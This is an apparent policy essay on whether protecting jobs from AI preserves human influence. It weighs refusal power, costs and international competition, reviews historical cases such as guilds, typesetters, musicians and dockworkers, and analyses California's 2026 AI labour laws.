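The argument that protected jobs preserve human influence is weakest where it treats having to employ people as equivalent to needing them. A hospital that cannot treat patients without doctors depends on its doctors. If it could treat patients perfectly well without them, it would depend on them only because the law requires it to employ them, and it would have a financial interest in getting that law changed.

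### Jobs that carry a power to refuse

How much human influence a job preserves depends on how far the person in it can refuse or delay orders. In 2024, several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says their refusal probably prevented a greater catastrophe. Civil servants can also stall orders they consider unlawful. A leader who replaced both groups with obedient AI would no longer face this resistance.

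Part of the protection comes from having many people who decide separately. Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of ten commanders, each of whom has a 30 percent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten cooperate is about 3 percent. If ten copies of one AI model replace them, the copies will probably all obey or all refuse, so with the same 30 percent chance of refusal, the chance that all ten cooperate rises to about 70 percent. Real commanders watch one another before committing, so the chance that they all cooperate should be higher than 3 percent, but it would still be below 70 percent.

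Doctors and lawyers have a power of this kind on a smaller scale. Cory Doctorow's *AI is how bosses wage war on "professions"*, published on Pluralistic, defines a professional as someone whose code of conduct overrides the demands of employers and the state. A doctor, for example, is supposed to refuse an administrator's or police officer's order to harm a patient. A population that lost this protection would have less influence over employers and governments, though Doctorow is writing about managers who want staff that never say no and does not mention gradual disempowerment.

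Some workers have leverage because they can bring the economy to a halt. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay on disempowerment, argues that full employment would not preserve people's influence if their jobs were not essential. If AI ran the factories and trucks while people worked as personal chefs, podcasters and fitness instructors, a general strike would change nothing. Services make up about 80 percent of the French economy, yet workers in the other 20 percent can still paralyse the country. The essay admits that its theory is hard to disprove, because democracies could look healthy until AI took over the last essential physical jobs.

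| Protected workers | What they can withhold | What protection might preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and police | The use of force | A check on coups and repression |
| Judges and officials | Approval of unlawful decisions | A check on how the state treats people |
| Doctors and therapists | Care that would harm a patient, or a patient's secrets | A check on employers and the state, one patient at a time |
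| Truck drivers and dock workers | Food, fuel and other goods | The threat of a strike, as long as machines cannot take over |
| Taxi drivers and lawyers who draft wills | Little that customers could not do without for a while | Mainly the workers' pay |

The rows overlap, since a lawyer who drafts wills may also sue the government under the same licence. But if the aim is to preserve human influence, reserving lawsuits against the government for people matters far more than reserving wills. The safety monitors the Minneapolis council wanted in driverless taxis could have stopped a car, but they would have had no more say in city government than other voters.

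Pay gives people some influence because it makes them taxpayers and customers, but protection would have to cover a very large share of jobs to preserve much of that influence. Suppose AI took over all work except that of the roughly one in five American workers who hold a licence, and those workers together still earned a fifth of today's total pay. Even if the economy did not grow, the labour share would fall from 52.8 percent to about 11 percent, and the government would have to rely mostly on taxes on AI and other capital.

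Protection is also likely to go to the wrong jobs for preserving human influence. Olson's theory suggests that it will go to well-organized occupations, whether or not their members have much power to refuse. Soldiers have that power, but American law forbids them to form a union, so no union will negotiate a contract clause that stops the army from replacing them.

Discretion also has dangers, since officers who can refuse to join a coup can also start one, and officials can stall lawful reforms that voters chose. Reserving such posts for people preserves the influence of whoever holds them, but the wider public shares in that influence only if courts and elections keep those people in check.

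### Whether a legal requirement can replace a real need

Workers with protected jobs depend on the legislature that protects them. Truck drivers can halt deliveries today because the trucks cannot go far without them. If the trucks could drive themselves and only a statute kept a person on board, a government could suspend the statute on the first day of a strike. The drivers would still earn their wages until then, but they would have largely lost the influence they had from being able to stop deliveries.

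Kulveit and colleagues say something close to this about people who live on state payments. A protected job is probably better than a payment, because the worker produces something, may belong to a union and can go to court if an employer breaks the rule. But both last only while politicians are willing to keep them.

A ban on automating a job can preserve more leverage than a requirement to keep a human in the role, if the ban prevents anyone from building the replacement. A government that repeals the ban in a day would still need time to assemble a fleet of driverless trucks or an army of drones. If the law instead requires a person in every driverless truck, companies can still perfect the truck. Because such requirements let the technology develop, they usually burden the public less than bans, but they are also less likely to keep anyone necessary.

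Kulveit and colleagues doubt protections of any kind, writing that measures to limit AI's influence "will likely serve mostly as stopgaps". One of their reasons is that the more value a rule gives up, the more reason people have to evade it. If only lawyers could prepare wills, at an extra $300 each, many customers would turn to a general-purpose chatbot. A rule that judges must be human costs each citizen very little and is hard to break openly, although a judge could still let AI write the rulings. Evasion is harder to detect in armies and intelligence services because they keep much of their use of AI secret.

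A stopgap is useful if people use the time to work on lasting solutions. Kulveit and colleagues accept that such limits may be important steps towards sturdier solutions, including faster and more representative democratic procedures and AI delegates that argue faithfully for people's interests. Protecting occupations produces none of these, and might delay them if people whose jobs are safe for now see no urgency.

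### Countries that hold back

Competition between countries is another reason to expect protections to fail. If some countries give up the economic benefits of AI and others do not, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least say. Suppose two countries start equally rich, but one grows at 2.5 percent a year instead of 3 percent because it protects more jobs. The other would be about 10 percent richer after 20 years and about 28 percent richer after 50.

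A country can reserve therapy or will-writing for people without becoming much weaker abroad. Reserving military posts could weaken it more, and these are the posts where a person's refusal to obey matters most. Forethought argues that protecting democracy is pointless if the democracy does not survive foreign competition, so it favours safeguards that slow AI adoption as little as possible. A legislature could limit how much autonomous force one person may command, require several people to authorize its use, or make the government log everything its AI systems do. Developers could also train government AI to obey the law and not just its instructions.

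These measures would preserve some power to refuse without reserving many jobs for people, and they seem better suited to the problem than most occupational protection. Unlike most officials, AI systems also leave records that auditors can search. But a leader who controls a law-abiding model may be able to have it retrained much faster than anyone could retrain an officer corps.

### People who only sign

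Protecting a job from AI preserves human influence only if the person in it makes real decisions. Laws that keep a "human in the loop" are meant to maintain public trust, guard against machine errors and preserve a human element, according to Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*. But the people in these jobs may not have time for any of this. An official who must approve 400 AI decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. Doctorow, in Pluralistic, describes a hypothetical therapist who watches 20 chatbot sessions at once as an "accountability sink", whose real function is to take the blame when a patient comes to harm.

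People can lose influence even in jobs where they do much of the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that teams of people and AI will compete with people who work alone. These teams could win because they are more efficient, even if their output no longer reflects the values of their human members. If so, the public would gain little from having a person in every protected job.

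Human reviewers can exercise real judgment. In Utah's pilot of prescription renewals, the reviewing physicians disagreed with 9 percent of the AI's recommendations to renew. These physicians were qualified to do the whole job themselves. A reviewer who has never done the work, or who last did it ten years ago, will find it harder to spot a mistake, so a rule that requires a signature may become less useful over time. Colorado's requirement that therapists take part in sessions in real time preserves more human judgment than a signature would, but it also gives up more of the saving from using AI.

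### Incumbents who use their influence for themselves

Even if protected jobs give workers real leverage, the public may not benefit. A doctors' association that can shut down hospitals may use that power to raise doctors' pay or to keep nurses from doing more of the work. Licensing has often benefited incumbents at other people's expense, and a licence that also excludes AI would not obviously make its holders more public-spirited.

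Defenders of job protections can reply that workers acting out of self-interest can still obstruct a would-be autocrat. Union members who struck over their own wages have also won shorter working days and other gains for people outside the union. *Strike while AI is hot*, from the British think tank IPPR, argues for rebuilding workers' power nationally so that the gains from AI are broadly shared. The reply is fairly convincing for unions that cover many occupations, because their members' interests are closer to the public's. It is much less convincing for an association with 10,000 members, whose campaigns may also lead the public to discount other warnings about AI.

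### A break-even calculation

Suppose that a country's protections cost 0.5 percent of consumption a year for ten years. In the United States that would be roughly $100 billion a year, about 400 times the net loss in the wills example, so it represents a broad programme of protection. Over ten years the cost adds up to 5 percent of one year's consumption. Suppose also that people would consider a permanent loss of influence as bad as losing twenty years' consumption. Without discounting the future, protection pays if

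reduction in the chance of the loss × 20 > 0.05,

which means that it must cut the chance by more than 0.25 percentage points, for example from 10 percent to below 9.75 percent.

| Effect of protection on the chance of permanent loss | Benefit, in years of consumption | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts it by 1 percentage point | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Cuts it by 0.25 points | 0.05 | 0 |
| No effect | 0 | −0.05 |
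| Raises it by 0.25 points | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| Raises it by 1 point | −0.20 | −0.25 |

The threshold is low because the assumed loss is large. If people stayed rich and lost only their influence, they might value that loss at five years' consumption, and protection would have to reduce the chance of it by 1 percentage point to be worthwhile. Protection could also cost more, because it might slow innovation. If that left consumption 2.5 percent lower for 40 years, the cost would be a full year's consumption. With the loss still valued at the original twenty years' consumption, the threshold would then be 5 percentage points.

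With a cost near 0.5 percent, though, the answer depends mostly on whether protection lowers the risk, raises it or leaves it unchanged, which nobody has measured. Protection could raise the risk if it helped less democratic countries get ahead, or if a long fight over taxi jobs used up the political effort needed for rules on military AI. Suppose someone sees a 10 percent chance that protection cuts the risk by 3 percentage points and otherwise expects no effect. The average cut is then 0.3 points, just enough to justify the cost. If they also see a 10 percent chance that protection raises the risk by 1 point, the average cut falls to 0.2 points, which is too small to justify it.

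The calculation changes slightly if protection only postpones the loss. At a discount rate of 2 percent a year, postponing a loss of twenty years' consumption by one year is worth about 0.4 years' consumption. With a 10 percent chance that the loss is coming soon, the delay is worth 0.04 years' consumption on average, slightly less than the 0.05 that protection costs. Protection would have to delay the loss by about 15 months to cover its cost.

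The calculation treats all protection as one programme, but a legislature can choose which jobs to reserve. Requiring human judges might cost 0.01 percent of consumption a year, mainly in salaries and slower decisions. Paying that for ten years would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of permanently losing human influence by just 1 in 20,000, and judges who can rule against the government could plausibly achieve that. Requiring a human driver in every taxi would cost much more and would affect the risk mainly through the drivers' pay.

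## How long past protections against machines lasted

If protecting jobs from AI is at best a stopgap, much depends on how long the protection lasts. Some earlier protections against machines lasted centuries, others a couple of years. Some of the workers who kept their pay longest lost all say over the work.

### Craft guilds and new techniques

Craft guilds controlled entry to many urban trades in Europe for more than 500 years, and economic historians still disagree about whether customers benefited. Ogilvie (2014), in *The Economics of Guilds*, argues that guilds survived because they served powerful groups, not because they were efficient. Masters kept competitors out, rulers enforced the masters' privileges, and the two shared the excess profits. In a later book, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Medieval Guilds* (2019), she accepts that guilds sometimes benefited the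 wider public, but finds that overall they enriched their members at the expense of consumers and outsiders, and reduced threats from innovators.

In *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe*, Epstein (1998) argued that guilds arose to pass on skills. A master had little reason to train an apprentice who could then leave for a rival, unless a guild held the apprentice to his term. Workers who travelled between towns spread new techniques, and the guilds' limits on competition let inventors profit from their ideas for a while. Rural households that worked for merchants were the guilds' main competitors, and Epstein thought they used more inventions than they produced. In *Guilds, Innovation, and the European Economy, 1400-1800*, Epstein and Prak cite other historians who found that guilds could absorb change. Epstein and Ogilvie debated the matter in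 a journal in 2007 and 2008, according to *The Trouble with Guilds*.

The ribbon loom let one worker weave a dozen or more ribbons at once, and ribbon makers in much of Europe resisted it. The Holy Roman Emperor banned it in 1685 and again in 1719, and Saxony did not openly allow it until 1765. Merchants in Basel, however, had smuggled a loom out of Holland in the 1660s and built an export industry on it. The ban protected German ribbon makers from looms in their own towns for about 80 years, but they still had to compete with ribbons woven on looms elsewhere.

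Epstein's theory is consistent with this case, because he expected guilds to welcome inventions that made skilled work better and to resist expensive equipment that replaced it. But this makes guilds an unpromising model for AI even on his more favourable account. Ogilvie also points out that guilds often excused masters' sons from requirements that outsiders had to meet, and that many barred women and Jews regardless of skill, which is hard to explain if their main purpose was to teach.

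Frey's view that guilds held back growth fits the case of the ribbon loom, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much guilds in general raised prices. Guild masters had control because they owned the workshops, trained the workers and inspected the goods. They lost it mainly because governments abolished the guilds, in France in 1791 and in most German states during the nineteenth century.

### Printers and the type nobody used

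Around 1900, American advertisers began sending newspapers moulds from which a paper could cast a finished advertisement without setting any type. The International Typographical Union responded with contracts that required its members to set the advertisement again, according to Time's *The Press*. Printers set, proofread and corrected this "bogus" type and then threw it away.

The rule lasted for at least 70 years because newspapers could not publish without their printers. When New York publishers tried to end it, 30 night-shift printers at the Herald Tribune left work to check how much bogus type had piled up. The paper fired them, and the union got them reinstated the same day, as Time's *The Press* also reported. Publishers paid for the wasted work and presumably passed some of the cost on to advertisers and readers.

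Computers threatened far more of the printers' work than the moulds had. According to Time's *Unions*, the New York Post tried to install one to set type in the 1960s, but the owner got rid of it after the union demanded half of the savings on wages. The journalists' union was almost as worried as the publishers, because its members would lose their jobs if papers closed. New York had seven major daily newspapers in 1962 and only three by 1967. A 114-day printers' strike contributed to the decline, though television and the move to the suburbs also hurt the papers.

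In 1974 the three remaining papers and the union reached an impasse over automation, according to *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away* (2019). The Times and the Daily News then signed an 11-year contract that let them automate freely and guaranteed about 1,800 printers a job for life. The Times set its last pages in hot metal in 1978. The printers kept their jobs, but the papers could now publish without them and did not replace them as they retired. The national union merged into a larger one in the 1980s. Its Washington local lasted unusually long, largely because its members always had work at the government's printing house, according to the postal workers' union (APWU, 2003).

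### The musicians' recording ban

James Petrillo, who led the American Federation of Musicians, believed that records had taken up to 60 percent of live music jobs, according to DownBeat (2024). He called his members out on strike from the recording studios on August 1, 1942. The strike ended a little over 27 months later, on November 11, 1944, according to University of Maryland Libraries' *The Recording Ban of 1942*.

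Record companies could hold out because they had spent the previous three months stockpiling recordings. Most singers did not belong to the union, so the companies also recorded them with vocal groups instead of bands. In February 1943 the union proposed collecting a royalty on every record and distributing the money to unemployed musicians. The companies refused to pay into a fund that the union alone controlled, according to Local 802 AFM's *The Silence Was Deafening*.

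The smaller companies gave in first, and RCA Victor followed later. One of its managers said the alternative was to abandon the record business (Motion Picture Herald, 1944). More than 600 labels eventually paid the royalty, which funded free public concerts across the United States and Canada (Defrancesco, 2022).

Record buyers lost two years of new band music and then paid at most a few cents more per record. Each musician also gained little. Petrillo expected the fund to grow by $4 million a year, about $29 for each of the union's roughly 136,000 members. The fund could pay for some concerts but not replace many full-time jobs. In 1947 Congress prohibited employers from paying into funds that a union alone controlled. After a second strike in 1948, an independent trustee took over the money. The royalty long outlasted the recording ban, but it gave musicians no control over whether radio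 stations and dance halls played records.

### The dockworkers' bargain of 1960

West Coast dockworkers instead sold their right to obstruct machines. ILWU Local 19's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement (M&M)* (1960) reproduces the terms their union and employers agreed to on October 18, 1960. Employers could change working methods, introduce labour-saving devices and stop hiring unnecessary men. In return, they would pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million.

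The fund guaranteed dockworkers a minimum weekly pay if new methods reduced their hours, but not if trade declined. It also paid for benefits such as early retirement. It covered only men who were already fully registered, and employers did not have to replace those who left. The annual contribution was about $310 per registered man, or roughly $3,500 in today's money.

Containers then cut the labour needed to handle a ship's cargo from 11,088 hours to about 850, according to Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement*. By 1963 the union was demanding more machines, because employers were making men work harder without buying any. In 1965 an arbitrator ordered the employers to supply more forklifts and winches.

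*Can a book written about the 1960s negotiations offer a path* (Air Freight News, 2023) takes its employment figures from a book by Lincoln Fairley, the union's former research director. The cost figures below come from *Why Containerization Didn't Reduce Ocean Shipping Costs, At First* (Bridgman, 2021) and are adjusted for the price of goods in general.

| | West Coast | East and Gulf Coasts |
|---|---|---|
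| Union dockworkers, 1960 | 16,002 | 27,998 |
| Union dockworkers, 1970 | 14,381 | 18,197 |
| Change in employment | −10% | −35% |
| Fall in labour cost per ton, 1966–75 | 37% | 14% (New York) |
| Fall that higher productivity would have allowed | 65% | 58% (New York) |

Fairley reported that no West Coast dockworker had been laid off by 1979. Average annual earnings rose from $8,626 in 1970 to $16,410 in 1977, an increase of about a fifth after inflation. The East Coast union resisted containers harder and lost a larger share of its jobs. That comparison makes the 1960 agreement look more effective than it was, because West Coast ports also gained from booming trade with Asia. Their container traffic grew from under half a million tons in 1960 to 8.7 million in 1970.

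Shippers had to wait about a decade for much of the saving. Wage costs per ton fell quickly, but employers spent part of the saving on payments to dockworkers for lost work. Bridgman attributes the delay to weak competition. On each coast, a single union represented dockworkers in every port, so shippers could not avoid it by using the next port. The size of the delay on the West Coast is uncertain. Labour costs there fell by 61 percent relative to the value of exports, close to what productivity would have allowed, but Bridgman warns that changes in the mix of exports can distort this measure.

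*Why the 1971-72 ILWU Strike Failed*, a critical account on FoundSF, says the dockworkers' union surrendered control over jobs for cash. That is largely right about the working rules. Unlike the printers, though, the dockworkers were still needed even in a highly mechanized port, and in 1971 they held their first strike in 23 years.

### The East Coast contract and automated ports

East Coast dockworkers still have some of the protection they won against containers. Marc Levinson, who wrote a history of the shipping container, notes that New York dockworkers were still receiving money from a tax on containers in 2005 for work they had supposedly lost. Their union's current contract keeps a royalty, dating from 1960, of $1 per ton of cargo in containers that union members did not pack. Inflation has reduced the value of that dollar to about nine cents.

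After a three-day strike in 2024, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) won a raise in top hourly pay from $39 to $63 over six years, according to Fortune (2025). Nearly 99 percent of voting members approved the deal (ILA's *Rank-and-File Members of International Longshoremen's Association At Atlantic and Gulf Coast Ports* (2025)). USMX's *Master Contract* bans equipment "devoid of human interaction" and remotely operated cranes for loading and unloading ships until September 30, 2030.

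The contract is less strict about other technology. A terminal that wants it must negotiate with the local union for up to 120 days. A joint committee then has 30 days to settle any disagreement, and after that an arbitrator makes a binding decision, so the union can delay this technology but cannot veto it. New yard cranes may be remotely operated, but each needs its own operator whenever the terminal serves ships and trucks at the same time. A terminal that breaks the technology rules owes $10,000 a day.

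The cost to shippers depends on whether automation would make the ports more productive, and the evidence is mixed. The Government Accountability Office's *Port Infrastructure* (2024) found that all ten of the largest American container ports use some automation, though only four use automated equipment to move cargo. Some operators said the equipment let them stack containers more densely, while others said it moved containers more slowly.

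The Pacific Maritime Association (2022), which represents the employers, published the figures most favourable to automation in a study of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Two automated terminals there sometimes processed containers more than twice as fast as conventional ones. Paid union hours rose by 31.5 percent at the automated terminals and by 13.9 percent at the others, according to Air Freight News. A rival study funded by the union concluded that automation hurts the economy (Transport Topics' *Port Automation Hurts Economy, Says Study Funded by Longshore Union*). Neither study is strong evidence about ports in general, because there were only two automated terminals and an unusual surge in cargo.

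Broader surveys are less favourable to automation. King (2019) reported a McKinsey survey in which automated ports had 15 to 35 percent lower operating costs but 7 to 15 percent lower productivity. The OECD International Transport Forum's *Container Port Automation* found that automated terminals were no more productive than conventional ones, according to Freight News. A consultant said in The Loadstar's *The paradoxes of port productivity* that terminals automate mainly because they expect a shortage of workers.

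On this evidence, the East Coast ban probably costs shippers much less than a ban on containers would have cost them in the 1960s. The East Coast ban's cost could grow before 2030 if AI makes unstaffed equipment much better.

### Hollywood writers

Film and television writers won some of the first contract terms on generative AI after a 148-day strike in 2023. Studios could not make writers use AI, and they could not treat AI output as a writer's work or as source material. Doing so might have reduced the pay and credit of the person who rewrote it. Members ratified the contract with 99 percent of the vote, and it ran until May 1, 2026 (Michigan Public, 2023).

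The next contract runs until May 1, 2030, and keeps all of these protections, according to the Writers Guild of America (WGA, 2026). It also requires studios to tell the guild if they license writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system. The guild can then ask for talks, including on payment, but the summary of the terms lists no right to refuse the license and no guaranteed fee. Support fell to 90 percent in the ratification vote, which the WGA announced on April 24, 2026.

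The AI terms have survived their first renegotiation, but they protect pay and credit more than the number of jobs. The guild counted about 1,800 television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season, 42 percent fewer than in the season before. The drop was mainly due to the strike, which interrupted production, and to studios ordering fewer shows, which the contract cannot prevent, rather than to AI.

### When AI replaces the product as well as the worker

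The dockworkers had unusual leverage because cranes could replace their labor but not the port itself. AI can compete with the employer too. A law firm may agree not to replace its lawyers, but its clients can still take their questions to a chatbot. A studio may keep its writers but lose viewers to AI-made videos from companies that never signed the guild's contract. Agreements like the printers' and the writers' would then protect a share of a shrinking business, much as the German ban left ribbon makers to compete with Basel.

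Licensing laws might protect workers for longer than union contracts do, at least where customers cannot easily get the service from a chatbot. A licensing law binds every seller and has no expiry date unless the legislature includes one, whereas the dockworkers and writers have to bargain again in 2030.

The past may be too encouraging in other ways. These unions were strong enough to win terms that people still write about, but many weaker groups of workers got nothing. Dockworkers could leave gradually because trade was growing and their children could find other jobs. If AI spreads across many occupations within a few years, waiting for people to retire will be too slow, and there may be fewer other jobs.

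Even so, the 1960 agreement suggests letting AI in and compensating existing workers from the savings, instead of keeping it out. In the wills example, a charge of about $108 on each AI-written will would raise the $150 million a year that lawyers stand to lose. A will would then cost about $208, still far below the $400 that people pay under a ban, and the charge could fall as current lawyers retired.

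The dockworkers' employers could pay for the bargain because they received the savings. When someone asks a chatbot for a will, no law firm saves any money, so a government would have to collect the money for a similar bargain from AI companies. It could feasibly charge a company that sells wills, but charging for a general-purpose chatbot would be harder because its owner may not know which conversations replaced a lawyer.

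## California's 2026 laws, rule by rule

The AI laws that California's unions won in 2026 mostly restrict how employers and businesses use AI. Unlike the dockworkers' bargain, they do not pay workers a share of the savings. Union leaders pressed Governor Gavin Newsom to sign nine bills and said his decisions would affect their support for any presidential run, according to Johnson's *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (2026). He signed seven and vetoed two.

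Winning support from the same unions does not make the laws alike. Four questions help to show how each one affects the public:

- Whom does it cover?
- Does it preserve pay, discretion or access to a person?
- Who bears the cost?
- Does it bar AI or set conditions on its use?

### Firing, layoffs and surveillance

Senate Bill 947 regulates software that helps employers discipline or fire people. From July 1, 2027, an employer may not rely *solely* on an automated system for these decisions, according to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes a stricter rule, a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone. Under the final text, if an employer relies *primarily* on a system, a person must corroborate the result. The employer must then tell the worker in writing that it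 used the system and that a person reviewed the decision, and the worker can ask for a description of the personal data behind it. The law covers private employers of any size and most public ones, though a union contract can waive it in exchange for other protection from algorithmic management.

The law lets the reviewer rely only on the data the software used, which could make the review fairly weak. Suppose a warehouse's software ranks a packer as the slowest on the shift because her scanner was broken for an hour. A reviewer who looks only at the scanner data will probably confirm the mistake, while one who asks her supervisor may catch it. The law preserves some human discretion but leaves it with managers, who can still decide to replace the packer with a robot.

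Employers bear the cost first. If a review takes two hours of a manager's time at $60 an hour, it costs $120, while the civil penalty for a violation is $500. If that penalty were the only risk, an employer would save money by skipping reviews when it expected to be penalized for less than about a quarter of them. But prosecutors can also seek punitive damages, and once they show that an employer used such a system, the employer has to prove that it complied or did not primarily rely on the system.

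Newsom had vetoed an earlier version, SB 7, in October 2025. He shared its author's concerns but thought the rules were too broad, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). He also objected that it overlapped with new rules from the state's privacy agency, as Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act* explains. Legislators narrowed the new bill, as successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. They removed workers' rights to sue and to get a copy of the last 12 months of their data. They also replaced "worker" with "employee" and dropped most references to "deactivation", which usually means cutting someone off from a work app. The final law therefore probably leaves out many drivers and couriers who work as independent contractors.

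Senate Bill 951 requires employers to disclose AI's role in layoffs but does not limit layoffs. California employers already had to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, relocation or closure, according to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026). Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that they must now add information about AI if it or other automation wholly or substantially caused the displacement. The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the bill, says the state's employment department must also study how AI affects hiring.

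This information could help people beyond the affected workers. The case for slowing automation depends heavily on how fast AI displaces people, which students choosing a career would also want to know. Disclosure is also cheap. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026) estimates that an earlier, broader version would cost the state $1.8 million initially and at least $400,000 a year afterwards. The initial cost is about five cents per Californian.

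The notices may not be very accurate, because employers judge for themselves whether AI was a substantial cause. A company that fears bad publicity could blame weak demand, and one that wants to impress investors could exaggerate AI's role. GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), which seems to summarize an earlier draft, also includes notice of AI-related hiring freezes and a right for displaced workers to bid first for other jobs with the employer. The final law works through existing layoff notices, so a firm that shrinks by not replacing people who leave probably has nothing to report.

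The California Chamber of Commerce opposed both Senate bills because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua. SB 951 does add compliance costs, but only where an employer already has to write a notice.

With certain exceptions, Assembly Bill 1883 bans public and private employers from using AI to infer employees' emotions or to collect data from their brains and nervous systems, but other surveillance remains legal (CalMatters' *AB 1883*, 2026; Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance*). Johnson spoke to Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at the health provider Kaiser Permanente. She has struggled with software that scores her empathy, because her voice is hoarse. Patients might benefit from software that made call handlers kinder, but a score that penalizes a hoarse voice seems unlikely to do that.

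The California Farm Bureau objects in *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) that AB 1883 severely restrains safety and management tools, including productivity monitoring. That seems overstated, since HR Dive reports that the law leaves most monitoring alone and allows tools that ensure safety. The Farm Bureau also warned that employees could sue, but amendments had removed that right, according to the *Bill Tracker* of the California Hospital Association, which had also opposed the bill.

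### Clinicians who disagree with the software

Summaries of Assembly Bill 1979 differ on how much it requires. The California Federation of Labor Unions says it requires licensed health professionals to remain the decision-makers in clinical practice. A release from the governor's office, reproduced in *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026), describes laws that let clinicians use their own judgment when AI tools inform a patient's care. The union National Nurses United published a similar description.

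The difference matters for a service like Utah's prescription pilot, in which AI will eventually renew prescriptions before anyone checks them. A duty for clinicians to make every decision would prohibit this, while a right to use their own judgment protects clinicians already involved in a patient's care but does not by itself require a clinician to be involved. If AB 1979 creates only the right, it preserves clinicians' discretion with fairly little downside and still allows autonomous services that other rules permit. The law also protects medical records that people share with consumer health chatbots, which benefits patients without protecting anyone's job.

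A companion bill, AB 2575, would have protected nurses and other workers providing direct patient care when they overrode a clinical AI tool. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, employers could not have punished them for an override within their scope of practice, and workers could have reported any retaliation to the state's labour commissioner. A developer or hospital sued over harm from the tool could not have argued in its defence that a clinician should have overridden it.

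AB 2575 appears to have been one of the two bills Newsom vetoed, both of which Johnson describes as protecting health care workers. Suppose software rates a patient as safe to wait, but a nurse suspects sepsis. A right to use her own judgment doesn't help the patient if she keeps quiet for fear of being disciplined for causing delays. If the patient then dies, the hospital can try to blame her. But the bill would also have barred employers from punishing workers solely for relying on the software, which could have made it harder to discipline a nurse who followed an obviously wrong recommendation.

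### Teachers who must be people

Assembly Bill 2148, which Newsom signed on June 30, is one of the shortest of the laws. It defines public school employees and contractors working in public schools as natural persons, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2148* (2026). The original bill would have stopped schools from requiring staff to use education technology. Legislators cut it back because of concerns about how it would work in practice, according to Local News Matters' *New California law ensures K-12 students are being taught by humans* (2026). The Senate then passed it 37 to 0.

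The bill's sponsor, the teachers' union CFT, argued that the threat was already real, claiming in its *AB 2148 sponsor letter* that technology has replaced every teacher at two private Alpha Schools in California. The law does not apply to private schools. It also does not set class sizes or ban AI tutors, so it would not stop a public school from putting one adult in charge of 60 pupils who learn from software.

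AB 2148 therefore guarantees pupils some access to a person but does little to protect the number of teaching jobs. It costs taxpayers almost nothing today, because few public schools would replace their whole staff anyway. The cost could rise if software became able to teach well by itself. A teacher who costs $120,000 a year and has 25 pupils costs $4,800 per pupil, but replacing the teacher would save less because someone would still have to look after the children.

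Senate Bill 928 prohibits the California State University from replacing faculty with AI. The California Faculty Association, the faculty union, sponsored the bill. State law already required community college instructors to be people (California Legislature's *AB 2148 (Muratsuchi)*).

SB 928 may protect pay more directly than the school law does, depending on what counts as replacement. If the university lets lecturers' contracts expire and moves their courses to an AI system, faculty could argue that this counts. Adult students need less supervision than children, so the case for requiring a person depends more on whether lecturers teach and advise better than software. Some students might prefer a cheaper course without a lecturer and would have to look for one elsewhere.

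### A person on the phone within 15 minutes

The Communications Workers of America, whose members include call-centre staff, sponsored Assembly Bill 1609, but customers may gain more from it than the union's members do. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must let customers ask for a human agent during business hours. They must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day.

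The final text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) gives companies considerable flexibility. "Commercially reasonable" standards designed to achieve compliance count as a good-faith effort. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The agent may be a contractor and does not have to work in California, so a company could comply by hiring agents abroad.

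When Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur introduced the bill in January, he wanted customers to be able to reach a person within five minutes. His office argued that failing to reach one can have serious consequences for people who need help with housing, utilities or health care (Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, 2026). The final law exempts hospitals' communications about care and billing, and telephone and water services that comply with existing rules, so it does not cover some of the cases he used to justify it.

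In the California Chamber of Commerce's *CalChamber Led Coalition Letter on CA AB 1609* (2026), a business coalition argued against a draft that included the five-minute limit. It warned that companies would need far more agents and would probably pass the cost on to consumers, and that rushed agents would make mistakes and let fraudsters into accounts. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* adds that companies use chatbots partly because demand goes up and down.

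The later amendments answer much of this objection. Suppose a call centre normally gets 10 requests a minute, each taking an agent six minutes, and the rate doubles for half an hour. Answering everyone within five minutes takes 103 agents, but answering them within 15 minutes takes only 80. A company that books appointments for the overflow could manage with little more than the 60 agents it normally needs.

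The coalition also warned that costs would be high even if legislators fixed the drafting. Suppose a company just above the revenue threshold needs agents to handle a million requests a year that it would otherwise have left to a chatbot. At six minutes per request and $30 an hour, the agents would cost $3 million, or 0.6 percent of revenue. If the company passed all of this on, a customer who spends $100 would pay about 60 cents more. That could be worth the money for people whose problems the chatbot cannot solve, but everyone else would be paying for a service they do not use.

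### Lawyers who use AI

Newsom also signed limits on AI in the practice of law (Law360, *Newsom Signs New AI Worker Protections, Atty Limits*). Lawyers may not hand core legal work such as drafting briefs to AI, according to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections*. The rule restricts the lawyer rather than the chatbot company, unlike the first version of New York's S7263.

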